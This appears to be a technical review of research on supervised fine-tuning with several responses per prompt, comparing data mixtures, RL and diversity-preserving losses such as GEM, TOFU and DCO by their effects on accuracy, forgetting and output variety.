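The table shows single-attempt accuracy, averaged over 32 attempts per problem. MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond are selections from the MATH and GPQA questions.

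| Training data and method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One trace, ordinary SFT | 57.8% | 48.8% | 89.5% | 60.1% | 34.1% |
| Four traces, ordinary SFT with random tokens | 58.2% | 52.0% | 88.5% | 60.0% | 32.3% |
| Four traces, set method with random pairing | 61.8% | 55.1% | 90.0% | 62.3% | 35.3% |
| Four traces, set method with best pairing | 64.1% | 58.1% | 90.0% | 60.4% | 38.9% |

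Ordinary SFT on four traces per prompt scored higher than SFT on one trace on the AIME competitions and slightly lower elsewhere. The lower scores are at most weak evidence of interference, because the two models also had different teachers. The one-trace model was trained on traces from GPT-OSS-120B at high reasoning effort, which were the most often correct, while three of the four traces for each prompt in the other dataset could come from less accurate sources.

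The researchers say that ordinary SFT on several traces collapses them into a single mode of reasoning. Their evidence is that the model behaved similarly whichever starting token it was given. But this model was trained with randomly assigned tokens, which even a model that had kept every mode would learn to ignore. The result shows that the tokens didn't control the reasoning, but it doesn't show that the variety was lost.

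The random-pairing version makes the source of the gains less clear. Its tokens are as uninformative as those in ordinary SFT, yet it scored 3.5 points higher on AIME 2024 and 3.1 points higher on AIME 2025. It draws a new pairing at each step and adds up the losses of all four traces for a question, whereas ordinary SFT treats them as four separate examples. These differences, or chance, must account for the improvement.

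Choosing the best pairing added another 2.3 and 3.0 points on AIME and 3.6 on LiveCodeBench, but lowered accuracy on GPQA Diamond by 1.9. On AIME, three points is about one problem. Matching traces to tokens probably helps with the hardest mathematics. These results suggest that how a model trains on several solutions can matter more than whether it has them.

A short round of reinforcement learning on 1,280 more questions then trained only the choice of starting token. It raised accuracy to 62.5% on GPQA Diamond and 42.1% on LiveCodeBench, so the model could evidently learn which style of reasoning suited a question. Both AIME scores, however, rose by less than a point.

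### When simpler targets worked better

Machine translation was an early case where less varied training data helped. Most translation models generate each word based on the previous ones. Non-autoregressive models predict all the words at once, which is much faster but makes the words hard to coordinate. Suppose a greeting has two equally common translations, "good morning" and "hello there". A model that picks the first and second words independently will produce "good there" or "hello morning" half the time.

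Developers of these models often replace the human translations with the output of an ordinary translation model, which is called knowledge distillation. Zhou, Gu and Neubig (2019), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Non-autoregressive Machine Translation*, found that this reduces the dataset's complexity and helps the faster models handle the remaining variation. The best level of complexity correlated strongly with the model's capacity, so stronger models benefited from more complex translations.

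A dataset can be too varied for a weak model even at $K = 1$. Human and distilled datasets can both have one translation per sentence, but the distilled one is easier to learn because the teacher translates similar sentences in similar ways. However, the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. Liu, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Selective Knowledge Distillation for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation*, therefore select targets that balance accuracy with ease of learning.

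A modern language model doesn't have the specific weakness in the greeting example, because it conditions the next word on "good". The translation results are therefore weak evidence that training on several responses per prompt would harm an 8-billion-parameter assistant. They better support the general point that a model must be able to represent a mixture to benefit from one.

DeepMind had a different reason for concentrating on some solutions when it trained AlphaCode, its 2022 system for programming contests. Its CodeContests dataset has many human solutions to each problem. Ordinary cross-entropy requires the model to give some probability to each one, but a contestant needs only one correct program. DeepMind called this a "one-of-many" task and used a modified loss that gives more weight to tokens the model already assigns high probability. The model can then learn mainly from solutions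 it is able to produce.

This is close to the maximum marginal likelihood loss that performed poorly for Ni and colleagues, which also favours solutions the model already prefers. But AlphaCode drew a very large number of samples per problem and varied them partly by putting randomly chosen problem tags and difficulty ratings in the prompt, which served much the same purpose as distinct prefixes. The system could therefore concentrate on a few solutions for each combination of tags and ratings and still try different approaches across combinations.

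### One attempt or many

When the aim is to reproduce a distribution, as in simulating survey answers, the responses to keep should be chosen at random, and a model that gives a narrower range of answers is wrong. For solving problems, the value of variety depends on how many attempts the user can make.

Suppose that method A solves 60% of problems and method B solves 50%. Whether A solves a problem is independent of whether B does, and each method always gives the same result on a given problem. One model always uses A, and another picks A or B with equal probability on each attempt.

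| Attempts per problem | Always uses A | Uses A or B equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 55% |
| 2 | 60% | 67.5% |
| 8 | 60% | 79.8% |

The varied model is worse with one attempt but much better with eight, provided that a test or reliable verifier can identify a correct answer. Without one, the user has to pick a response, and part of the advantage disappears. Even if methods A and B look very different, mixing in B can help only if it solves some problems that A can't.

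With starting tokens, a developer can postpone this choice until the model is in use. For a single attempt, Jia and colleagues either use the token that matched the most distinct traces during training or let the model pick one after reinforcement learning. For six attempts, they use each token once and take a majority vote.

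## Do varied training responses improve generalisation beyond the training distribution?

No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of extra responses per prompt on out-of-distribution generalisation. Amin and colleagues tested only on new prompts from their training datasets, and studies that test other kinds of task usually change several properties of the training data at once. The best-supported finding from those studies is that models lose less of their existing ability when the training responses resemble what they would have written anyway.

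Suppose a developer has 1,000 programming problems with one human solution each, and replaces those solutions with four per problem sampled from the model itself. If the fine-tuned model then does better on unfamiliar tasks, there are three possible reasons:

- Each prompt has four responses instead of one.
- The responses are closer to the model's own outputs.
- There are 4,000 training pairs instead of 1,000.

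A developer who also rewords the problems changes a fourth property, the variety of the prompts.

Doing better on unfamiliar tasks can mean transfer, which is a gain on tasks that the training data didn't cover, or retention, which is keeping abilities the model already had. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that many comparisons of SFT with RL measure only retention. A model that hasn't been fine-tuned has perfect retention and no transfer, so evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

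### Does SFT memorise while RL generalises?

Much of the recent debate began with *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. According to the survey *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), they trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task. After SFT, the model did well on the versions it was trained on but poorly on altered ones, while RL that rewarded correct outcomes improved performance on both. In the card game, for example, jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the altered version.

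Lin and Zhang (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, replied that the problem lies in the training data. When they varied the prompts during training, SFT generalised to new versions of the instructions. Training on worked reasoning also helped with harder tasks, such as larger puzzle grids and five-card hands. With both changes, SFT matched or beat the RL baselines on their benchmarks.

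This is evidence for varied prompts, and extra responses to each prompt probably wouldn't have had the same effect. If kings always count as 10 in training, a model can ignore the instruction that sets their value without increasing its loss. Training on four solutions to each hand wouldn't change this, because all four would use the same value.

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk et al., 2024) suggests that a model can generalise well without producing varied output. In its experiments on summarisation and instruction following, training on human feedback generalised better than SFT to new inputs, especially those very different from the training data, but greatly reduced the variety of the output. However, RL trains a model on many of its own samples, so a model with narrow output may still have trained on varied responses.

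### Training on the model's own correct answers

Gupta, Nandwani and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Self-to-Supervised Fine-Tuning for Generalization in Large Language Models*, tested closeness with one response per prompt throughout. Their method, S3FT, chooses the response in three steps:

1. The model answers the training prompt. If a judge accepts the answer as equivalent to the reference, S3FT uses it.
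2. Otherwise, the model paraphrases the reference answer, and S3FT uses the paraphrase if the judge accepts it.
3. If both fail, S3FT uses the original reference.

A reference answer can differ greatly in style from the model's own answer, even when both are correct. In one example, where the task was to write a function that adds two lists, the model assigned a log probability of −84.3 to the reference program and −36.6 to its own correct program, making its own about 5 × 10²⁰ times as likely. Part of this difference comes from length, because the reference spreads the same calculation over more lines.

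The researchers fine-tuned Mistral 7B Instruct with LoRA on GSM8K, the programming set MBPP and questions about Wikipedia passages. They compared S3FT with ordinary SFT and with SDFT, an earlier method that trains on the model's paraphrases of the references. They measured retention by the model's average score on four other benchmarks, which was 64.6 before fine-tuning.

| Fine-tuned on | Method | Accuracy on that task | Average on the other benchmarks |
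|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | References | 53.4% | 60.2 |
| GSM8K | Paraphrases (SDFT) | 54.8% | 61.2 |
| GSM8K | Own correct answers (S3FT) | 56.9% | 62.1 |
| MBPP | References | 32.8% | 61.9 |
| MBPP | Paraphrases (SDFT) | 35.8% | 63.1 |
| MBPP | Own correct answers (S3FT) | 39.4% | 63.6 |
| Wikipedia questions | References | 60.0% | 58.8 |
| Wikipedia questions | Paraphrases (SDFT) | 67.1% | 61.8 |
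| Wikipedia questions | Own correct answers (S3FT) | 67.1% | 62.1 |

S3FT cut the performance drop on the other benchmarks by roughly half or more, without lowering accuracy on the trained task. Weaker training would also have reduced the drop, but would be unlikely to raise accuracy on the trained task as well.

The TruthfulQA benchmark, which tests common misconceptions, accounts for 63 to 78% of S3FT's retention gain over ordinary SFT. After training on GSM8K, for example, the TruthfulQA score was 48.0 with ordinary SFT and 53.7 with S3FT, while the gap on each of the other three benchmarks was at most 1.2 points.

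Gupta and colleagues motivate their method by noting that a prompt can have several valid responses, but they never train on more than one per prompt. Their results support choosing a valid response close to the model's own output, but don't show whether adding a second response would help.

### Why closeness might protect other abilities

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, looked for a quantity that predicts how much a model forgets. The best predictor was the average KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, measured on prompts from the new task:

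$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

The first test used a small image network and a task with several valid answers. The network was given a handwritten digit and had to name any even digit if the image showed an even one, or any odd digit if it showed an odd one. SFT used one labelling, chosen arbitrarily from the many valid ones, while RL rewarded any valid digit. The researchers then measured how much the network had forgotten about classifying pictures of clothing.

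The KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting. The size of the change in the network's weights explained only 34 to 58%, depending on the measure. Two arbitrary labellings gave the same relationship between divergence and forgetting. In language-model experiments, where the estimates were noisier, the divergence explained 71%.

The researchers also calculated which perfectly accurate labelling was closest to the original network. SFT on those labels forgot less than RL did. In another test, SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with RL matched RL's balance between learning and forgetting. These two tests are the best evidence that the distribution of the training responses matters more than the choice between SFT and RL.

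The researchers compared four methods of training Qwen2.5 3B Instruct on chemistry questions. The two that used samples from the current model caused less forgetting than the two that used fixed outside data, whether or not they also penalised wrong answers. But the first two methods also drew fresh responses throughout training, so they differed from the others in the number of responses as well as in how close those responses were to the model's own output.

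A lemma in the same paper links closeness to variety. Among all distributions that contain only correct responses, the closest to the original model is the one produced by sampling from that model and discarding the errors. Suppose a model writes a merge sort 60% of the time, a quicksort 20% and a broken program 20%. These are the divergences of some error-free alternatives from that starting point, in nats:

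| Merge sort / quicksort | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 75 / 25 (the model's own correct samples) | 0.22 |
| 50 / 50 | 0.37 |
| 100 / 0 | 0.51 |
| 0 / 100 | 1.61 |

Dropping the quicksorts and forcing an even split both move the model further from where it started. By this reasoning, a developer who wants to preserve the model's other abilities should keep its own mixture of responses rather than maximise variety.

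The lemma doesn't require several responses per prompt, because single correct responses sampled at random for each prompt already follow the 75/25 mixture across a large dataset. The lemma measures divergence in the opposite direction from the formula that best predicted forgetting, although both directions predicted it well in the image experiment (96% and 93%).

### Answers from several stages of training

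*TMS* trains on several responses per prompt that are close to the model's own outputs. Its method, trajectory-mixed supervision, first runs ordinary SFT and saves ten checkpoints. Each checkpoint generates one response to every training prompt, so with the reference response, each prompt has up to eleven. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on a random checkpoint's response three quarters of the time and on the reference response otherwise.

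The researchers compared this with three kinds of single-response training. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. The second column gives the model's average score on six tasks, each measured after training on that task. The third gives the average change in score on the five tasks not used in each training run. ARC-Challenge has school science questions, and HotpotQA has questions that require facts from several documents.

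| Training responses | Trained task | Other five tasks | ARC-Challenge | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.9 | – | 80.5 | 53.6 |
| One from a stronger model | 70.2 | −39.2 | 42.7 | 24.1 |
| One from the original model | 67.1 | −29.3 | 51.8 | 33.1 |
| One from the final SFT model | 69.1 | −35.1 | 45.2 | 28.4 |
| Mixture from ten checkpoints | 70.8 | −2.3 | 79.2 | 51.7 |
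| RL (GRPO, a common method) | 70.8 | −1.9 | 80.2 | 53.1 |

Trajectory mixing kept nearly all of the original model's ability. Training on the original model's own responses helped much less, so closeness to the original model doesn't explain the result on its own. The researchers conclude that the benefit comes mainly from mixing responses from different stages of training, but to establish that they would also need to train on ten responses from a single checkpoint, which they didn't do.

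Their test of different parts of the training run comes close to this missing control. When they drew model-written responses only from the last third or so of the checkpoints, scores on the other five tasks fell by an average of 2.0 points, compared with 35.1 points when they used one response from the final model. Late checkpoints should write much like the final model, so the comparison mainly changes the number of model-written responses per prompt, from one to about four. The mixture also included the reference responses, but training on those alone caused even more forgetting.

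This is the best evidence so far that the number of responses matters for retention. The paper says that using only late checkpoints can bring back some brittleness on the held-out benchmarks, but it gives no figures. In another test, with compute held fixed, results improved as the number of checkpoints rose from two to about eight or ten, then levelled off. Changing the number of checkpoints also changes which stages of training they come from.

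The amount of forgetting in the single-response runs is a reason for caution. In *TMS*, ordinary SFT lowered ARC-Challenge scores by 16 to 38 points across five models, while Gupta and colleagues saw average losses of 3 to 6 points on their benchmarks. *TMS* updated all the model's weights instead of using LoRA, which could explain part of the difference.

The single-response models may also have trained for far too long. The paper reports two epochs of training with 256 examples per update, which is about 59 updates for the 7,500 training problems in MATH. But its record of one SFT run goes up to 5,000 updates, or about 170 epochs, by which point the training loss had fallen to 0.04. The MATH score at that point was 62.4%, the same as for ordinary SFT in the main results. If the baselines did train for that long, the experiment shows that extra responses help in a case of extreme memorisation.

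Stopping SFT earlier would not have matched trajectory mixing, however. After 500 SFT updates, Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 52.5% on MATH and 59.1% on ARC-Challenge, compared with 62.8% and 65.4% with trajectory mixing.

Training the 3-billion-parameter model on the original model's own responses raised its MATH score from 62.0% to 77.4% and lowered its ARC-Challenge score by 29 points. This is puzzling, because if those responses are ordinary random samples, the model already matches their distribution and the expected gradient at the start of training is zero. Memorising one noisy sample per prompt could explain the fall. The rise suggests that the researchers sampled at a low temperature or removed wrong answers, either of which would change the target distribution.

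Trajectory mixing also preserved safety behaviour better than ordinary SFT. Qwen2.5 7B models complied with 74.2% of one set of jailbreak prompts (attempts to get around a model's safety training) after ordinary SFT, 65.9% after trajectory mixing and 65.2% after RL. The missing control affects this result in the same way.

### Several solutions per problem and transfer from mathematics

Hou, Zhang and colleagues came closest to testing whether extra responses improve transfer in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026). They trained Qwen2.5 7B on mathematics problems and tested it on 12 other tasks, including science, planning and language understanding. RL raised the average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8.

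During RL, the model attempted each problem eight times, while ordinary SFT used one correct solution per problem. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers built larger SFT datasets:

- One dataset had a single correct solution to each of about 10,000 problems that the model had solved during RL.
- Another had as many correct solutions to each problem as RL had produced, about 39,000 in total.
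- The largest added about 98,000 wrong solutions, for a total of about 138,000.

Training on 39,000 correct solutions instead of 10,000 substantially improved performance on the other tasks, bringing it close to the RL model's. Adding the wrong solutions raised it to the RL model's level or slightly above. The researchers report that a separate comparison that controlled for computation supports the effect of dataset size.

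The step from 10,000 to 39,000 examples tests the effect of more responses per prompt, because the problems stayed the same. But it also made the dataset nearly four times as large, and adding 29,000 new problems with one solution each might have helped more. The larger dataset also gives easier problems more weight, because each problem appears once for every time the model solved it during RL.

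The last step is harder to interpret because it added new prompts as well as wrong answers. At eight attempts each, 10,000 problems would give only 80,000 solutions, so the dataset of 138,000 must cover about 17,000 problems.

The dataset of 10,000 solvable problems led to better transfer than a larger one of about 15,000, which included problems the model had not solved during RL.

### Did the extra solutions teach more methods?

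Hou and colleagues think the larger datasets helped because they contained more of the rarer solution methods. They used a language model to label the methods in datasets with one, two, four and eight solutions per problem. They found 138 methods, and the larger datasets covered more of the rare ones. Models trained on the larger datasets also used rare methods more often on two general-knowledge benchmarks, and solved more questions with those methods.

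The measure of coverage favours larger datasets because a method counts as covered once it appears at least 100 times. A method used in 0.5% of solutions would appear about 75 times among 15,000 solutions and 600 times among 120,000, so it would count as covered only in the larger dataset, despite being equally common in both.

A theorem about a very simple transformer supports this explanation. Each training problem has $M$ valid answers, each matching one clue, and the prompt mixes all of the clues. An out-of-distribution prompt contains a single clue, so only the matching answer is correct. SFT does well on answers that make up at least $1/\log M$ of the training responses. If the test covers only answers with a share of $1/M$ or less, the expected accuracy is at most one half. With 100 valid answers, these thresholds are about 22% and 1%, but the theorem is for large $M$, so the exact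 values mean little.

The theorem depends on each method's share of the responses. Sampling more solutions from the same model doesn't change those shares on average, so the theorem supports changing the mix of methods, for example by adding a second source, more strongly than it supports drawing more responses from the same source.

The researchers tested such mixtures with one correct solution per problem, taken either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the RL-trained version of the model they were fine-tuning. A mixture with 70% from the RL-trained model gave the best average on the other tasks, ahead of either source alone. Solutions from the RL-trained model worked better than those from the stronger model, which is consistent with a benefit from closeness. But the RL-trained model already did well on those tasks, so its solutions may have been better examples.

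Some of these differences probably reflect the format of the answers. On MMLU-Pro, which has multiple-choice questions with up to ten options, the RL model scored 45.7%, while the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1%. Guessing would score about 10%, so the lower score suggests that the test software couldn't find an answer in most responses. This benchmark accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' averages over the 12 tasks. Kopiczko and colleagues found a similar problem when their models ran out of space before answering, so part of the apparent improvement in reasoning may come from learning to finish with a readable answer.

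### Facts stated in several ways

Varied training text has a clearer benefit when a model must use a fact in a new form. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on biographies of invented people. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of these people and tested them on the other half. Models trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text but rarely answered the questions correctly. Models trained on several versions of each biography, with different wording and sentence order, usually answered correctly.

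When the training data had several versions of some people's biographies, the models also became better at answering questions about people with only one. The models had apparently learned to store facts in a more usable way. This is good evidence that varied text can help beyond the examples that vary, but it comes from pretraining on simple synthetic facts, and the variants restated the same facts instead of giving different valid answers.

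Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, tested restatement in SFT by training three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on nine wordings of the correct answer to each question. They evaluated the models on three sets of factual questions. Accuracy was higher than with ordinary SFT in eight of the nine model and question-set pairs, and the average gain across all nine was 3.1 points.

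| Model | Training | TriviaQA | SQuAD | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | None | 66.3% | 27.3% | 32.8% |
| Mistral 7B | Ordinary SFT | 62.0% | 24.8% | 33.0% |
| Mistral 7B | Nine wordings | 62.8% | 30.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | None | 69.3% | 27.0% | 31.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | Ordinary SFT | 55.5% | 21.5% | 26.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | Nine wordings | 60.8% | 26.0% | 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 58.8% | 26.8% | 24.8% |
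| Qwen2.5 7B | Ordinary SFT | 48.0% | 23.8% | 24.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Nine wordings | 51.8% | 26.3% | 23.8% |

Most of the apparent gain from varied responses was a smaller drop in performance after fine-tuning, not an improvement over the original models. On TriviaQA, all three models did worse after SFT than before it, whether they trained on one response or several per prompt. The scores fit tests of 400 questions. If the tests were that size, a three-point difference in any one comparison could easily be chance, although the overall pattern is fairly consistent. The models wrote the extra responses, so similarity to their own usual output may also have contributed. The study doesn't test other kinds of task.

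### Training on the spread of human labels

Peterson and colleagues (2019) tested varied targets more directly, in image classification, in *Human Uncertainty Makes Classification More Robust*. They collected about 50 human labels for each of 10,000 small photographs. They trained one set of networks on the usual single label for each image and another on the full distribution of human labels. If 80% of people called a blurred image a cat and 20% called it a dog, they trained the second set on those proportions.

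Training on the distributions improved performance on other image collections, including some quite different from the training images. It also made the networks harder to fool with small, deliberate changes to an image. The number and variety of the images stayed the same, so this is the clearest evidence that richer targets can improve out-of-distribution generalisation.

The benefit of training classifiers on many human labels per example may not carry over well to language models. Fifty labels give a good estimate of a distribution over ten classes, but fifty programs cover very little of the range of possible programs. The human labels also show which classes look alike, which could be the main reason they help. A merge sort and a quicksort for the same prompt don't necessarily provide similar information about other tasks.

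### Can a model learn to be varied in general?

Training for variety on one task can make a model more varied on others. Chat models strongly favour a few answers to prompts such as a request for a random number. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models* (2024), Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned models to spread their probability over all valid answers, and the effect generalised to other tasks.

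*Spectrum Tuning* (2025), by Sorensen and colleagues, extends this idea to a collection of more than 90 tasks with varied human judgements, numbers and text. The model sees examples from a distribution in its prompt and learns to generate new samples from that distribution. On datasets not used in training, the tuned models often covered more of the valid answers and matched the target distributions better. These results show that a useful skill transfers, but not that varied targets improve reasoning or performance on tasks with one right answer.

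Training on varied responses can also add variety where it does harm. Li and colleagues trained only on answers with the same meaning, but their models' answers became more varied in meaning on questions they couldn't answer correctly. Before this training, one model wrongly answered "Orange" all nine times when asked the colour of a football team's uniforms. After it, the model gave several different colours, all wrong.

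The researchers aimed for this because disagreement between samples makes a false answer easier to detect. On NQ-Open, the share of wrong answers that their detector missed fell from 33.7% to 19.0% when it was set to accept 80% of right answers. For a user who reads a single response, though, the answers were no better than before.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

A decisive experiment would change one property of the data at a time. A researcher could start with 8,000 problems that have several known methods of solution, and train the same model on these datasets:

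| Dataset | Problems | Responses per problem | Passes through the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different methods | 2,000 | 4, each with a different method | 4 |
| Reworded solutions | 2,000 | 4 versions of one method | 4 |
| Single solution | 2,000 | 1 | 16 |
| More problems | 8,000 | 1 | 4 |

Every run would use 32,000 training examples, counting repeats. The researcher would build each dataset twice, once from the model's own correct solutions and once from another model's, to measure the effect of how close the solutions are to the model's own output. The researcher would then compare the models using the checkpoint of each that scores best on separate validation problems.

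If different methods beat reworded solutions on unfamiliar tasks, the variety of methods matters. If both kinds do equally well and beat the single solution, the benefit comes from more text and less repetition. If training on 8,000 problems works best, the developer should spend the money on prompts, as the variance formula suggests for the training distribution.

Closeness and variety are hard to separate completely, because unusual methods are ones the model rarely uses. The researcher could reduce this confound by choosing sets of solutions with the same average log probability under the original model. The experiment would also be limited to problems that both source models can solve in four ways, which would exclude many of the hardest.

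The tests should include tasks that the original model does well, to measure retention, and tasks with room to improve, to measure transfer. Whether a response contains a readable answer should be scored separately from whether that answer is correct. For a model that gets about half of the questions right, detecting a two-point difference would take roughly 5,000 questions. It would also take several training runs per dataset to measure how much the results vary by chance.

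## Can a different loss preserve diversity without extra responses?

A developer who has only one response per prompt can change the loss instead of the data. Several proposed losses take less probability away from tokens missing from the training response. They usually make a model's output more varied and often raise pass@k, but they preserve probability on invalid alternatives as well as valid ones. Nobody seems to have compared any of them with training on several responses per prompt.

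### Four ways to soften cross-entropy

Under cross-entropy, a training step lowers the logit of every unobserved token in proportion to its current probability. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, changed those proportions. Their loss, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), replaces the model's probabilities $q_a$ in the gradient with a sharpened copy:

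$$\tilde q_a = \frac{q_a^{1/\beta}}{\sum_b q_b^{1/\beta}}, \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_{\text{GEM}}}{\partial z_a} = \tilde q_a - \mathbf{1}[a = y]$$

Setting $\beta = 1$ gives ordinary cross-entropy. Li and colleagues use 0.7, which shrinks small probabilities the most, so unlikely tokens lose much less than they would under cross-entropy.

Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, proved that GEM has the same gradient as cross-entropy computed at a temperature of $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.7$, a GEM model that fitted its data perfectly would therefore match the data at a sampling temperature of 0.7 and be too varied at 1.

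Chen, Liu and Meng (2026), in *SED-SFT*, kept cross-entropy and added a penalty at selected positions:

$$\ell_{\text{SED}} = -\log q_y + \lambda M \left(q_y - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The switch $M$ is 1 where the model's two or three most likely tokens have a combined probability below a threshold, and 0 elsewhere, so that the penalty leaves fixed phrases and other predictable tokens alone. In the best-performing setting, the penalty applies to the least certain 30% of positions. The researchers call the penalty entropy regularisation, but it is a quadratic term that pulls the observed token's probability towards 50%.

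Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, tempered focal loss (TOFU), combines GEM with focal loss, a method from computer vision that gives less weight to examples the model already predicts well. It multiplies GEM's gradient by

$$g(q_y) = (1-q_y)^\gamma - \gamma\, q_y (1-q_y)^{\gamma-1} \log q_y$$

With $\gamma = 2$, this weight is 1.22 for a training token that the model assigns a probability of 10% and 0.03 for one at 90%, so rare patterns in the data have more influence on training.

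The fourth loss limits confidence in whole answers. Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, proposed direct coverage optimisation (DCO), which maximises the chance that at least one of $N$ samples is the reference answer:

$$\ell_{\text{DCO}} = -\log\left(1 - (1 - \pi_\theta(y \mid x))^N\right)$$

The gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by a factor that shrinks as the answer's probability rises. With $N = 256$, an answer with a probability of 2% receives about 3% of the cross-entropy gradient.

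### What happens to one valid alternative

Suppose a model is choosing a sorting method. It gives 60% probability to a token that starts a merge sort, 30% to one that starts a quicksort and 10% to an invalid token. The training response is a merge sort. The table shows the probabilities after one step of size 1 on the logits. The last column shows the mixture that minimises each loss when the target is the 70/30 split from the A/B example.

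| Loss | Merge sort (observed) | Quicksort (valid) | Invalid token | Best fit to a 70/30 target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | – |
| Cross-entropy | 74.1% | 18.4% | 7.5% | 70/30 |
| SED-SFT, penalty active (λ = 1) | 72.6% | 19.6% | 7.8% | 64/36 |
| GEM (β = 0.7) | 71.4% | 20.3% | 8.3% | 64/36 |
| TOFU (β = 0.7, γ = 2) | 64.9% | 25.8% | 9.3% | 57/43 |
| DCO (N = 4) | 62.4% | 28.0% | 9.6% | 56/44 |

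All five losses make the quicksort less likely. The four alternatives to cross-entropy lower its probability by less, but they also lower the invalid token's probability by less. GEM weakens the downward push on the invalid token's logit by 47% relative to cross-entropy, but on the quicksort's by only 15%, because the invalid token is rarer. Some of the difference between rows comes from a smaller step, which a lower learning rate would also produce.

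When SED-SFT's switch uses the top two tokens, the penalty does not protect a clear choice between two methods. If two valid answers share all of the probability, their total is 100%, so the penalty is off and the best fit is 70/30.

None of these losses prevents collapse if the model memorises. When merge sort is the only response to this exact prompt, every loss in the table reaches its minimum at a merge-sort probability of 100%. SED-SFT's minimum would be at a lower probability only if $\lambda$ were above 1, and Chen, Liu and Meng use 1 in all their experiments. Li and colleagues describe a simpler version of GEM that stops once the observed token is the most likely, but with $\beta = 0.7$ GEM has no such stopping point.

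### Why not reward entropy directly?

The obvious way to encourage variety is to add a bonus for the entropy of the model's predictions. Li and colleagues tried this and found fragments of foreign words and other nonsense in the output. They blamed a gradient that grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero. Klypa and Cherednichenko showed that the gradient grows this way only when it is taken with respect to the probability. Training uses the gradient with respect to the logit, which goes to zero.

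The nonsense can still be explained without an infinite gradient. If the bonus has weight $w$ and the model's entropy is $H$, the combined push on an unobserved token's logit is

$$q_a\left[w(-\log q_a - H) - 1\right]$$

With $w = 0.1$, the value Li and colleagues chose, and an entropy of 0.4 nats, this is positive for every token with a probability below about 1 in 33,000. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, most of which make no sense in any given context. The loss raises the logit of each only slightly, but it does so for a great many tokens. GEM avoids this because it lowers the logit of every unobserved token.

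### Do the models find more correct answers?

Li and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B for three epochs on about 61,000 responses from UltraFeedback, then sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

| Test | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat win rate, one response | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Chat win rate, best of 32 | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 75.5% | 82.5% |
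| GSM8K, pass@16 | 88.8% | 91.1% |

GEM improved results over many samples but barely changed single-attempt results. It also reduced forgetting. Across six general benchmarks, including GSM8K, the average drop after fine-tuning was 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 with cross-entropy.

The comparison would be more convincing if it had varied the temperature. If both models fitted their data perfectly, sampling the GEM model at a temperature of 0.6 would be the same as sampling the cross-entropy model at about 0.86. Li and colleagues argue that a higher temperature adds nonsense, but these results don't include the cross-entropy model at 0.86. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that real fine-tuning stops well short of a perfect fit, so the two models can still differ. Temperature could account for part of the gain or very little of it.

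It is also unclear how much diversity cross-entropy training removes. It lowered Li and colleagues' embedding measure of diversity only from the base model's 14.2 to 13.9, while GEM raised it to 15.4. The base model had five worked examples in its prompt, which may have made its output less varied than usual.

Klypa and Cherednichenko found a much larger drop in variety when they trained six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters for one epoch on Alpaca, a set of about 52,000 instructions with responses. They used Self-BLEU, which measures the overlap in wording between samples, so lower scores mean more variety. For OLMo 2 13B answering short prompts, the score was 13.9 before fine-tuning, 45.0 after training with cross-entropy, 27.0 with GEM and 21.3 with TOFU. An AI judge rated the quality of these answers at 3.8 out of 5 before fine-tuning, 4.3 with cross-entropy, and 4.1 with both GEM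 and TOFU.

In mathematics, TOFU's extra variety sometimes came with a large drop in average accuracy. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, it raised the share of GSM8K problems solved at least once from 81.7% to 88.0%, but average accuracy fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. The researchers describe average accuracy as stagnant or slightly lower, which understates a 13-point drop. On the same test, GEM lowered the share of problems solved at least once to 76.2% and raised average accuracy slightly, to 61.5%, so it did not repeat the pass@k advantage it had in Li and colleagues' experiments.

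Chen, Raventós and colleagues found a similar trade-off with DCO. They trained Llama 3 8B on worked solutions to MATH problems for five epochs. DCO with $N = 64$ solved 64.3% of test problems within 64 attempts, compared with 60.9% for cross-entropy. But it solved only 7.8% on the first attempt, compared with 9.9% for cross-entropy.

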